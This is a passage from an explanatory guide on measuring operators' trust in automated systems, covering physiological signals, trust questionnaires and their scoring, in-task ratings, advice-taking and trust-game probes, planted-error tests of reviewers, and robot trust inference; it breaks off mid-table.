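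A Q² of 0.64 does not show that the model can follow changes in trust closely. For each trial it predicted, its training data included five others from the same person, day and system version. Some participants gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones. If differences between people and days accounted for 60% of the variation, a model that predicted only each person's average for the day would score about 0.60. The paper does not compare its model with this simpler one. The model's predictions generally rose and fell with the ratings but were less accurate for people whose trust varied widely. In one of the ten tests, the error ranged from 0.07 for the best-predicted participant to 0.21 for the worst.

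The bodily signals may also explain only part of the model's performance, because the model could also use the system's language style and participants' ratings, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system's recommendations. The team left the question of how few sensors would be enough for future work. In a simulated spacecraft docking task, Kintz and colleagues estimated trust well without any bodily signals by combining operators' actions with information about the task and the operators' backgrounds.

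Rindfuss and colleagues caution that their model is limited in predicting the trust of people outside its training data. When they left a person out of training entirely, the predictions got worse because people differed so much, though they do not report how much worse. A company using such a model would probably need to collect sensor data and trust ratings from each new operator first.

Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026), in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, estimated trust from EEG alone in ten people doing the same satellite task. Their model treats trust as a state that carries over from one moment to the next. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings, compared with 0.36 for a simpler model that treated each moment separately. This test also used new trials from people whose other trials had been used to train the model.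 Each estimate also drew on EEG recorded later in the trial, which would not be available in live use.

### The US Army study

In *Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023) searched existing data for signals that correlate with trust. Seven soldiers had spent two weeks in a simulator, operating a crewed armoured vehicle and two robotic ones through 17 combat scenarios. In some scenarios, they had extra automated aids, such as voice commands. The soldiers completed two questionnaires about trust in the automated systems and one about trust in their teammates. The researchers compared the answers with about 300 physiological and behavioural variables.

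For the heart and breathing measures, they subtracted each soldier's resting values and found these correlations:

| Average during the mission | System Trustworthiness questionnaire | Trust in Automation questionnaire | Perceived trustworthiness of teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.37 | −0.02 | 0.04 |
| Heart rate variability | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0.22 |
| Breathing rate | 0.31 | 0.53 | −0.21 |

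All three correlations in the first column are statistically significant, as are the 0.53 and the 0.22. But a correlation of 0.37 means that heart rate accounts for only about 14% of the variation in trust ratings. The two questionnaires about machines also give different results for heart rate.

Where trust in machines correlated significantly with heart rate or breathing, higher trust went with faster rates. This is also surprising, because if trust makes people calmer, it should slow both. One possible explanation is that soldiers valued the automated systems most in the busiest missions, when their hearts were beating faster anyway.

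A separate analysis of 287 physiological variables found stronger correlations, between 0.57 and 0.71 in size. For example, soldiers gave higher ratings to "I can trust the system" when their pupil size varied more (0.60). These figures are probably too high, because the analysts ran thousands of tests and kept only results that passed a very strict threshold. In a small dataset, correlations that pass such a threshold tend to be overestimates.

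The heart and breathing analysis also appears to treat repeated missions by the same seven soldiers as independent, so a correlation could come from lasting differences between soldiers even if no soldier's heart rate changed with their trust. The team analyzed speech with a method for finding changes within each soldier, which would have been better here as well. Crowell and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and say it is unclear whether changes in trust caused the changes in physiology.

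### Separating trust from workload, stress and surprise

Workload can rise and fall with trust. In *PPTP* (2025), people working with a robot reported the least trust and mental load on the easiest task and the most on the hardest. A model classified their trust from bodily signals with 78.5% accuracy, but it may have been detecting workload. Experimenters can use several controls to separate trust from other causes of these signals.

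| Other cause | Control | Result that would point to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Combine easy and busy tasks with reliable and unreliable systems, in random order | The signal differs between systems at the same workload |
| Stress | Present the same danger with the system in control and with a person in control | The signal depends on who or what is in control |
| Surprise | Include rare events that are not failures, such as an unexpected but correct detour | Failures produce a different response from equally rare harmless events |
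| Fatigue and novelty | Vary the order of the systems from person to person | The difference between systems remains in every order |
| Light and movement | Keep screen brightness constant and exclude moments around key presses | The signal still differs between systems |

Kintz and colleagues used part of this approach, varying task load in random order and asking about trust and workload separately. Separate ratings matter because an unreliable system also creates work for the operator, who has to catch its errors.

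With both ratings, the analyst can calculate how strongly the signal is related to trust after allowing for workload. This is the partial correlation:

r(ST·W) = [r(ST) − r(SW) × r(TW)] ÷ √{[1 − r(SW)²] × [1 − r(TW)²]},

where S is the signal, T is trust and W is workload. Suppose skin conductance has a correlation of 0.4 with trust and 0.6 with workload, and trust and workload also have a correlation of 0.6. The partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.36) ÷ 0.64, or about 0.06. Almost all of the apparent link with trust is then explained by workload. Workload ratings contain errors too, so in practice this correction often removes too little.

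### Errors inherited from self-reports

Models like these learn to predict people's ratings of their own trust, so they also learn any consistent errors in those ratings. If supervisors overstate their trust because their manager will see the ratings, the model will overestimate trust too. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out over many ratings. But they also affect the test data, so even a perfect estimate of trust would not match every rating.

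Qin and colleagues acknowledge that slider ratings are not an objective ground truth and recommend adding behaviour and questionnaires in future work. Rindfuss and colleagues checked their slider against a longer trust questionnaire and found good agreement (adjusted R² = 0.72). This supports using a quick rating, but the slider and the questionnaire are both self-reports and could share the same bias.

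### Where operators can use these sensors

Gaze is the most practical signal to measure while a system is in use, because a camera in a car or below a supervisor's screen can track the eyes without the operator wearing anything. *Integrating trust in automation into driver state monitoring systems* (Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, 2019) considers adding trust to what driver monitoring systems track. Glasses, sunlight and head movements can still spoil the data, so the log should record when tracking failed.

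Researchers can also record heart rate and breathing while people work. The soldiers in the Army study wore a 50-gram chest strap. Skin conductance is more awkward to measure in people who use their hands, since the satellite experiment required electrodes on two fingers. These sensors work best in trials where researchers also know the operator's workload and movements.

Brain recordings are still practical mainly in laboratories and simulators. In the satellite experiment, two trained people helped each participant put on the sensors, including a cap for the brain recordings. Rindfuss and colleagues consider it unrealistic for operators to wear all six kinds of sensor at work, partly because of the discomfort, and suggest that one or two might be enough for live use. Brain responses to single events are also harder to use during ordinary work, because the analyst has to know exactly when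 each event happened and there may be no clear moment when the operator notices an error.

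## Asking operators how much they trust the system

Analysts who rely on behaviour and bodily signals have to guess an operator's reasons. Asking the operator is more direct, and it works even before the operator has used the system.

Asking operators how much they trust the system is an active measure, so it can interrupt their work and change their trust. A supervisor who has just been asked "How safe is it to let the drone land at the school?" may watch the next landing more closely. Researchers can estimate this effect by leaving the questions out of some randomly chosen shifts and comparing how often supervisors check the drone in shifts with and without them.

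### The main questionnaires

A trust questionnaire is a list of statements or questions, called items, that the operator rates. The analyst averages the ratings. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed 173 experiments published up to June 2021 and identified 62 different questionnaires. In about a third of the experiments, the researchers used a questionnaire they had developed themselves.

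The most popular questionnaire was Jian, Bisantz and Drury's 2000 checklist, which was used in 21.7% of the experiments. The table compares it with four others: Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction; Körber's Trust in Automation scale; Wojton and colleagues' Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), developed for defence testing; and a scale that Hoffman and colleagues put together for AI systems that explain their outputs.

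| Questionnaire | Items | Response scale | Sample item | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian checklist | 12 | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | "I am wary of the system" | Overall trust and distrust |
| Trust Perception Scale | 40, or 14 in the short form | 0% to 100% of the time, in steps of 10 | How often the robot will "function successfully" | Mainly performance, with some items on communication |
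| Körber's scale | 19 | 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | "I trust the system" | Reliability, predictability, the developers' intentions, familiarity, propensity to trust, overall trust |
| TOAST | 9 | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) | "I understand what the system should do" | Understanding of the system, and its performance |
| Hoffman's AI scale | 8 | 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) | "The outputs of the tool are very predictable" | Confidence, reliability, predictability, wariness |

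The Jian checklist has an odd vocabulary because of how its makers built it. They had 30 students judge how closely words were related to trust, then wrote an item for each cluster of words. Razin and Feigh point out that the final items came from the clusters for trust between people, although the study also produced clusters for trust in machines. The machine clusters would have led to different items, including "The system is loyal". The makers also dropped words such as "competence" and "predictable", yet experimenters often use the checklist to measure trust in a system's competence.

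The Trust Perception Scale has the most concrete response format. An operator who answers that a drone will function successfully 90% of the time has made a testable prediction. The overall score is harder to interpret because it averages that prediction with others, such as how often the drone will provide feedback.

Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, much as Mayer and colleagues do for trust between people. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue that grades questionnaires for robot research, gives Körber's scale 62%, partly because the final items do not capture that definition. Razin and Feigh, who graded the statistical evidence, rate its reliability and validity as good, so both verdicts can be right. Researchers can use the scale with some confidence to find out whether operators think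 a system is dependable, but it is less suitable for finding out what risks they would accept.

TOAST produces separate scores for understanding and performance, which is useful in testing. A supervisor who rates a drone's performance highly but reports little understanding of its limits may be about to overtrust it. If someone who understands the drone well rates its performance poorly, that could be a fair judgement of a poor machine.

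Hoffman's scale draws heavily on older ones, including the Jian checklist. One item combines two statements, that the user is confident in the tool and that it works well, so someone who agrees with only one of them can't answer accurately.

### What the questionnaires have in common

Razin and Feigh also combined results from 15 studies that measured how the parts of trust relate to each other. In the resulting model, people's general faith in technology and their familiarity with similar systems affect how well they think they and the system understand each other. That understanding supports the expectations that the system can do the job, serves the operator's goals, and will follow rules and norms. Together these expectations form overall trust, which influences whether the person intends to use the system.

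The three expectations had similar partial correlations with overall trust: 0.47 for capability, 0.40 for following rules and 0.37 for supporting the operator's goals. A questionnaire that covers only capability could therefore miss much that is relevant to trust. For example, a supervisor may be sure that a drone lands well but doubt that it protects the privacy of the people it films.

After a correction for publication bias, overall trust had a partial correlation of 0.63 with the intention to use the system, which leaves more than half of the variation in intentions unexplained. Questionnaires measured both trust and intention, and people who say they intend to use a system may not do so. The details of the model are tentative. Of the 29 relationships that Razin and Feigh examined, 15 rest on a single source, and most of those with three or more sources varied widely between studies.

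### How well researchers have tested them

A good questionnaire needs reliability, meaning consistent answers, and validity, meaning that it measures what its makers intended. Razin and Feigh found no analysis of either for 24% of the 62 questionnaires. For another 24%, the only evidence was Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer the different items. In its standardized form,

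α = k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r],

where k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between them. Adding items raises alpha even if they are no better than the existing ones. With an average correlation of 0.3, three items give an alpha of 0.56 and twelve give 0.84.

Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one. They also recommend keeping it below 0.95, because a very high alpha suggests that several items are rewordings of the same question. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.95 for an adapted questionnaire on working with industrial robots and describes this as very high consistency. By Razin and Feigh's standard, a value this high may mean that the questionnaire could be shorter.

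Researchers commonly check validity with factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and fill in the Jian checklist. The items formed two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, instead of the single group they were supposed to form. The team argues that trust and distrust are distinct states of mind.

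Razin and Feigh are more doubtful, because negatively worded items tend to cluster whatever their subject. An event that raises distrust without lowering trust by a similar amount would be better evidence that the two are separate states. For example, a supervisor who learns that a drone is secretly recording passers-by might become suspicious of it while still trusting its landings. Until there is more evidence of this kind, analysts who use the checklist should report the trust and distrust scores separately as well as the total.

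Different questionnaires may not measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) examined how established trust scales relate and reached that conclusion in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*. A score of 5 on one scale therefore can't replace a score of 5 on another, even if both run from 1 to 7.

Researchers also often change the wording, drop items or use a different response scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how the Jian checklist has been used, warns that such changes can easily undo the validation. Replacing "the system" with "the drone" is probably harmless, but dropping the five negative items would remove all the questions about distrust.

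Razin and Feigh prefer a 39-item questionnaire by McKnight and colleagues for measuring trust in detail before and after use, with Körber's as a shorter alternative. They suggest Merritt's six-item scale, which mainly covers capability and overall trust, for quick repeated measurement. They advise using at least three items where possible.

### Whether the scores respond to changes in trust

A questionnaire can produce consistent results and still miss a change in trust. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys designed to measure trust in people or in ordinary automation may not capture trust within teams of people and autonomous agents.

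A single question may detect changes in trust as well as a longer questionnaire. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared the Jian checklist, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust questionnaire, and a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage task, and found all three equally sensitive to changes in trust. This is encouraging for anyone who can ask only one question, but the result comes from one scenario, and a single question can't show which part of trust has changed.

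A change in trust is easier to detect when it is large compared with how much scores vary between people. Dividing the change by the standard deviation of the scores gives the effect size, d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of equal size at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 16 ÷ d² people in each. Suppose a new landing routine lowers supervisors' trust by 5 points out of 100. If scores have a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5 and each group needs 64 people. If a noisier questionnaire raises the standard deviation to 15, each group needs 144.

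*When To Seek Help* (2024) used the 40-item Trust Perception Scale to compare two policies for deciding when an autonomous system should ask its human supervisor for help. The mean score was 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after working with a policy that ignored the supervisor's trust, and 50.7 after working with one that took it into account. The 5.8-point difference between the policies was statistically significant (p = 0.034). The 6.7-point rise from before the experiment to the policy that considered trust was larger but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), possibly because people's answers varied more before they had seen the system work.

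### Ratings during the task

Even the 14-item version of the Trust Perception Scale is too long to fill in after every landing. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) used it at five points in an experiment, which is enough to compare phases but not to follow trust from one event to the next. For that, researchers usually ask a single question, such as "How much do you trust the drone right now?", with a slider for the answer.

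More frequent ratings show more precisely when trust changed. Suppose a drone lands every two minutes and the supervisor rates their trust every ten. If a rating is lower than the one before, any of the five landings in between could be responsible. A rating after each landing would narrow the cause down to one.

Those extra ratings also take time and attention. Rindfuss and colleagues asked for a rating every 45 seconds in their satellite experiment. If each rating takes five seconds and the task pauses for it, asking that often uses up 10% of the session, while asking every five minutes uses less than 2%. The total time lost may be higher, because people need time to pick up the task again. They may also get bored and start repeating their previous answer.

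Another option is to let operators change their rating whenever they like. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) argues that ratings at regular intervals can't identify the events that change trust, whereas an immediate rating can. If a robot behaves erratically and then completes its task, a person can lower the rating at once, before the success affects it. However, a supervisor who doesn't touch the slider for ten minutes may not have changed their mind, or may have been too busy to update the rating. An occasional prompt would help distinguish these cases.

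In most work with drones, a sensible compromise would be to ask supervisors for a rating between tasks, after a fixed number of landings, and to let them give extra ratings at any time. Asking during a difficult landing would distract them when attention matters most. Asking only after failures would teach them that a question means something has gone wrong.

Ratings also depend on whether the question comes before or after the outcome. A supervisor who is asked "How likely is the next landing to be safe?" reports an expectation. A rating the same supervisor gives just after a safe landing partly reflects relief, so analysts should keep the two kinds of rating separate.

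Some evidence suggests that quick ratings reflect more than a passing mood. In an experiment by Hartzler and colleagues, behaviours that indicate high trust were more common when people reported high trust on a new real-time measure. But a single rating contains a lot of random error. Razin and Feigh, citing Körber, identify high variance in repeated measurements as the biggest weakness of measures that reduce trust to one dimension. Averaging several ratings reduces this error but makes changes between them harder to see. Researchers can also use a model to decide when another question is worth asking.

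### Scoring a questionnaire by hand

Suppose a supervisor rates four statements from the Jian checklist, once after a calm week and once after a windy one. A real study should use all twelve statements, but this example uses four to keep the arithmetic short.

| Statement | Calm week | Gusty week |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in the system | 6 | 4 |
| The system is dependable | 5 | 4 |
| The system is reliable | 6 | 5 |
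| I am wary of the system | 3 | 6 |

Agreeing with the last statement indicates low trust, so the analyst has to reverse its rating before combining it with the others. The rule is

reversed rating = lowest possible rating + highest possible rating − rating given.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the 3 becomes 1 + 7 − 3 = 5, and the 6 becomes 2. The trust score falls from (6 + 5 + 6 + 5) ÷ 4 = 5.5 in the calm week to (4 + 4 + 5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3.75 in the gusty week, a drop of 1.75 points.

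If the analyst forgot to reverse the last item, the scores would be 5.0 and 4.75. Most of the fall would disappear, because the supervisor's growing wariness would count as growing trust. This mistake is easy to make when survey software calculates the average automatically.

To convert a score to a scale from 0 to 100, the analyst subtracts the lowest possible score, divides by the range and multiplies by 100. The calm week's 5.5 becomes (5.5 − 1) ÷ 6 × 100 = 75. A score of 75 does not mean that the supervisor expects 75% of landings to be safe. To measure that expectation, the analyst must ask about the chance of a safe landing.

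### What kind of number a trust score is

A rating of 6 expresses more trust than a rating of 5 from the same person, but the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as the step from 2 to 3. The scale is ordinal if only the order of the ratings is meaningful, and interval if equal steps also represent equal differences in trust. The type of scale determines which statistics make sense.

| Level of measurement | Suitable statistics |
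|---|---|
| Ordinal | Median, share of ratings above a chosen level, rank correlation, rank-sum test, ordinal regression |
| Interval | All of the above, plus mean, standard deviation, ordinary (Pearson) correlation, t-test, linear regression |

Neither level of measurement justifies saying that one operator trusts a system twice as much as another, because that would require a zero point at which there is no trust.

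The distinction can change which system has the higher average rating. Suppose five supervisors all give drone A a rating of 4, and give drone B ratings of 2, 3, 3, 7 and 7. Drone B has the higher mean, 4.4 against 4. But perhaps the top of the scale is compressed, so that a 7 is only one step above a 4. Counting each 7 as a 5 lowers drone B's mean to 3.6, below drone A's. The order of the ratings hasn't changed, and neither have the medians, which are 4 for drone A and 3 for drone B.

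A single rating is best treated as ordinal. Researchers usually treat the average of many items as interval, which often does little harm because uneven steps in different items partly cancel out. Linear regressions that predict trust from sensor data also treat single slider ratings as interval, which is harder to defend. A simple check is to run both a rank-sum test and a t-test on the ratings. If they lead to different conclusions, the finding may depend on the spacing of the scale.

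Different people's trust scores are not necessarily comparable, even when they are treated as interval data. One supervisor may give a 5 for the same level of trust that another rates a 6, so comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones is usually safer.

### Errors in the answers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and reverse-worded items reduce how much this bias affects the score. If someone rates every item on the Jian checklist one point too high, the seven positive items raise the score and the five negative ones lower it, leaving a net error of (7 − 5) ÷ 12, or about 0.17 points. The same bias adds 0.75 points on Hoffman's scale, which has one reversed item in eight, and a full point on TOAST, where all nine items are positive.

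But negative items can confuse people who read quickly, and they create the misleading clusters that worry Razin and Feigh. As an alternative, Razin and Feigh describe keeping every statement positive and reversing the order of the response options for some of them. With either method, the analyst should look for people who chose the same option throughout. Someone who strongly agrees that a drone is reliable and also that they are wary of it may not have read the questions.

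Negative items can also prompt distrust. The Jian checklist opens with five of them, including "The system is deceptive" and "The system behaves in an underhanded manner". Razin and Feigh warn that asking about deception can arouse suspicion in people who had never considered it. It is also rather strange to ask whether a delivery drone is deceptive. For a software agent that reports on its own work, deception may be what the researcher wants to ask about, but those items would be better placed at the end. Giving half of the participants a different order would show whether it affects the scores.

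A questionnaire at the end of a shift depends on the operator's memory. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* notes that such reports may miss moment-to-moment changes in trust. A supervisor who saw 40 good landings and then a crash may report low trust for the whole shift. It helps to ask sooner, to ask about specific landings, and to give the supervisor a list of the day's flights.

People may also give the answers they think others want. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this social desirability bias among the limits of self-reports. The pressure is stronger when a manager has championed the system or the vendor is running the survey. Operators can also understate their trust, for example if they fear the system will replace them. Someone independent should collect the answers and store them under code numbers,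 so that analysts can follow each person over time without the employer learning who said what. Promising anonymity is not enough if a team has only three supervisors and the report gives results for each team.

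## Setting up situations that reveal an operator's trust

A probe puts an operator in a situation where their trust affects what they do next. On a questionnaire, operators can easily report more or less trust than they have, because their answers have no consequences for them.

Testers can measure how much an operator changes an estimate after seeing a system's advice, or ask the operator to stake money on the system. They can also plant an error to see whether the operator notices it, or have the system choose actions that reveal how much the operator trusts it.

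### Advice shift

The tester asks the operator for an estimate, shows them the system's estimate and then asks again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the operator moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose a supervisor thinks a drone's battery will last 40 minutes. The drone's software predicts 60 minutes, and the supervisor raises their estimate to 55. The weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the supervisor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

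The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because it then divides by zero. It is also unstable when the two are close. If the supervisor starts at 59 minutes, sees 60 and settles on 61, the weight is 2. A weight above 1 means the supervisor moved past the advice, and a weight below 0 means they moved away from it. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports that such weights make up less than 5% of cases and that researchers usually replace them with 1 or 0, respectively.

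Advice can affect people even when its weight is 0. In the first of Schultze and colleagues' experiments, 27 students estimated the distances between European capitals and then saw advice that differed from their own estimates by 5% to 75%. When the advice was closest, they kept their original estimate about 80% of the time but became more confident in it. As the advice moved further away, its weight rose steeply and then slowly declined. A fair comparison of two systems therefore needs advice at similar distances from people's first estimates, and it helps to ask how confident people are before and after they see the advice.

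An average can hide how individuals respond to advice. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) describes people as either ignoring advice, adopting it or settling somewhere in between. It reports that the average weight people give to advice is usually 0.2 to 0.3. An average of 0.25 could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that one person in four adopted it and the rest ignored it. The difference matters to a company deciding which supervisors to retrain.

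The method of averaging can even change which source seems more trusted. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people played city managers who forecast things like the number of applications for a grant. The average weight of advice was 0.38 for an AI system described as the city's own, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. These averages left out cases where the advice was within five units of the first forecast. A second method fitted a single weight to everyone's answers for each source, which gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. It produced weights of 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55, so the city's system moved from last to first. The 95% interval for the 0.65 is 0.42 to 0.79, and each source came with different forecasting tasks, so neither ranking is good evidence about which source people trusted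 more.

The same experiment tested how much effort people would make to get advice. In some rounds they had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal assistant's forecast. With ten-character codes, people got the advice in 29.7% of rounds when the limit was ten seconds and in 19.6% when it was eight. The share of rounds in which they tried hardly changed, at 42.8% and 42.0%. Someone using effort as a sign of trust should therefore count attempts, because successes also depend on typing speed.

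Asking for a first estimate may affect the result, since people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have just given. A tester can instead compare people who saw the advice with a separate group who did not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for studies in which nobody answered twice, and calculates separately how often people accepted correct and incorrect advice. A tester who controls the advice can make some of it wrong in order to measure both rates. A supervisor who gives the same weight to good and bad battery predictions may trust the software, but is not telling the two apart.

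### Trust games

In a trust game, a person decides how much money to risk on a partner. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, gave each investor $10. The investor could send any part of it to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent. The trustee then decided how much to send back. If the investor sends x dollars and the trustee returns a share s of the tripled amount, the investor ends with

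10 − x + 3sx = 10 + (3s − 1)x.

The investor gains if the trustee returns more than a third. A purely selfish trustee would return nothing, and an investor who expected that would send nothing. But people typically send about half their money, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025).

In an experiment by Schniter and colleagues, some investors played with a person and others with a robot programmed to return money as people had in earlier games. The two groups invested similar amounts. Since the robot copied human behaviour, investors had reason to expect similar returns, so this result is little evidence of how much people trust robots that behave differently from humans.

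*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) used the game in a larger experiment to test the common worry that people trust chatbots more when they seem human. In the experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with different versions of an AI system and then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it. The most humanlike version had a human name, a warmer manner and less regular response times. People rated it as more humanlike than the plainest version but did not entrust more points to it. The data were precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. However, the conversations were about everyday topics such as food, and people might respond differently to a humanlike system that gives medical or financial advice.

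*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) argues that handing a task to an AI agent resembles the investor's choice, because the user commits money, time or computing power and may lose it if the agent fails. The resemblance is weaker for a delivery drone, because a supervisor mainly needs to know whether the drone can land safely, while the investor must judge whether a partner will share money. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* also notes that people often play the game separately from the work they do with the system.

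The amount sent depends on more than trust. Some people send money because they want the other player to have it, though that can't explain sending money to a robot unless a person benefits. Attitudes to risk matter too. An investor who cared only about average winnings would send all $10 if they expected more than a third back, and otherwise nothing, so someone who sends $5 may be cautious about risk.

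Testers can avoid some of these problems by making the bet about the task itself. They might let a supervisor choose between a bet that pays $10 if the drone's next landing is safe and a computer draw that pays $10 with a known probability. If the supervisor prefers the drone to a 90% draw, but prefers a 95% draw to the drone, they presumably think the chance of a safe landing is between 90% and 95%. Both options pay the same prize, so the supervisor's general attitude to risk should matter less. The bet should be on a landing that the supervisor cannot influence, because otherwise they could protect their winnings by taking over.

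### Planted errors

Testers can find out whether operators check a system's work by inserting a known error and seeing who notices. Airports have long done something similar with the screeners who examine X-ray images of luggage. The software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately reveals whether the item was a test image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself.

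Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at one European airport. The software aimed to add an image to 2.9% of bags. The average detection rate rose over the four years but stayed below 90% for the first two and a half. The airport also ran nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of those.

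Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. Those with a detection rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Planted images are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats a screener would catch, possibly because some are too easy to spot. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images at an airport unrealistic.

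This airport's machines did not detect explosives automatically, so the results reflect the screeners' own skill and attention. When a person supervises an automated system, missed errors can also reveal overreliance. But an operator may miss an error because they trusted the system and did not look, or because they looked and failed to recognize it. To tell which, testers can show the same errors to similar operators and tell them to check everything. If supervisors notice 90% of misplaced landing spots when told to check and 40% during ordinary work, most of the misses come from not checking. They may still have skipped the checks because of workload or boredom rather than trust.

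A planted error can help show whether people check an autonomous system's requests before approving them. A high approval rate alone could mean that people read every request and find nearly all of them fine, or that they approve without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of an AI agent's requests in ordinary use. It also reports that in a separate study of 1,053 people, reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous test requests.

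Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that two reviewers both turn down 3% of the harmless ones. The first also turns down every dangerous request, and so approves 96.9% of all requests. The second turns down only 3% of the dangerous ones, and so approves 97%. Their approval rates are almost identical, but an experimenter could easily tell them apart by planting a few dozen dangerous requests.

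Approval rates are still useful when testers plant errors. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so testers also need to know how often reviewers reject harmless requests.

### How many errors to plant

The number depends on how precise the detection rate has to be. For a 95% interval that extends a distance w on either side of the estimate, the tester needs about

n = 3.84 × p × (1 − p) ÷ w²

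planted errors, where p is the expected detection rate. If the tester has no idea what to expect, 50% is the safest assumption because it requires the most errors.

| Expected detection rate | Within 20 points | Within 10 points | Within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 96 | 384 |
| 80% | 15 | 61 | 246 |

About 100 planted errors are enough for many decisions. With only 24, an evaluator can tell an operator who catches nearly every error from one who catches almost none, but cannot tell a detection rate of 60% from one of 75%.

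With few errors, or a rate near 0% or 100%, this formula can give impossible results. If a supervisor catches 9 of 10 planted errors, the simple interval runs from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is now the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It runs from 60% to 98%, so a score of nine out of ten is compatible with missing more than a third of errors.

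Collecting enough data can take a long time. If a supervisor oversees 400 landings a month and testers plant an error in one of every 50, they get eight planted errors a month and need a year to collect 96. The supervisor's trust may change several times during that year. Testers could instead combine a month's results from 12 supervisors, but this would measure the group's trust and not any one person's.

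They would also need more errors to generalize to other supervisors, because results from the same person tend to be similar. With m errors per person and a correlation of r between one person's results, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. For eight errors per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, which raises the total from 96 errors to about 163. Collecting that many from 12 supervisors would take about seven weeks if the factor stayed at 1.7, and somewhat longer in practice because the factor rises with the number of errors per person.

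Ranking individual screeners requires a different calculation, based on reliability, which here means the share of the variation in detection rates that comes from real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues found that in the first six months, a reliability of 0.7 required 93 planted images per screener, 0.8 required 159 and 0.9 required 357. By the last six months, 0.7 required 189, because detection rates had risen so high that screeners differed less. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

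### Letting the system choose revealing actions

An autonomous system can also infer trust from how a person responds to its actions. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for a robot arm that clears a table with a person's help. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object themselves.

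The method uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical framework for choosing actions when some relevant facts are hidden. The robot can observe which objects remain but not the person's trust, which the model represents as a level from 1 to 7. The robot therefore keeps a probability for each level, and these probabilities make up its belief about the person's trust.

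The team gave each outcome a score, which the participants also knew:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot drops it | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

In the model, greater trust makes a person expect the robot to succeed more often. If they think the chance of success is q, the expected score from letting the robot continue is q × (score for success) + (1 − q) × (score for a drop). The probability that they let it continue is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−expected score)). For the glass, the expected score is positive only if q is above 75%.

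The choice of object determines how much the robot can learn. Suppose a person with low trust gives any object a 60% chance of surviving, and a person with high trust gives it a 90% chance. The robot initially assigns equal probability to low and high trust.

| Object the robot reaches for | Low-trust person lets it continue | High-trust person lets it continue | Robot's belief in high trust if the person lets it continue |
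|---|---|---|---|
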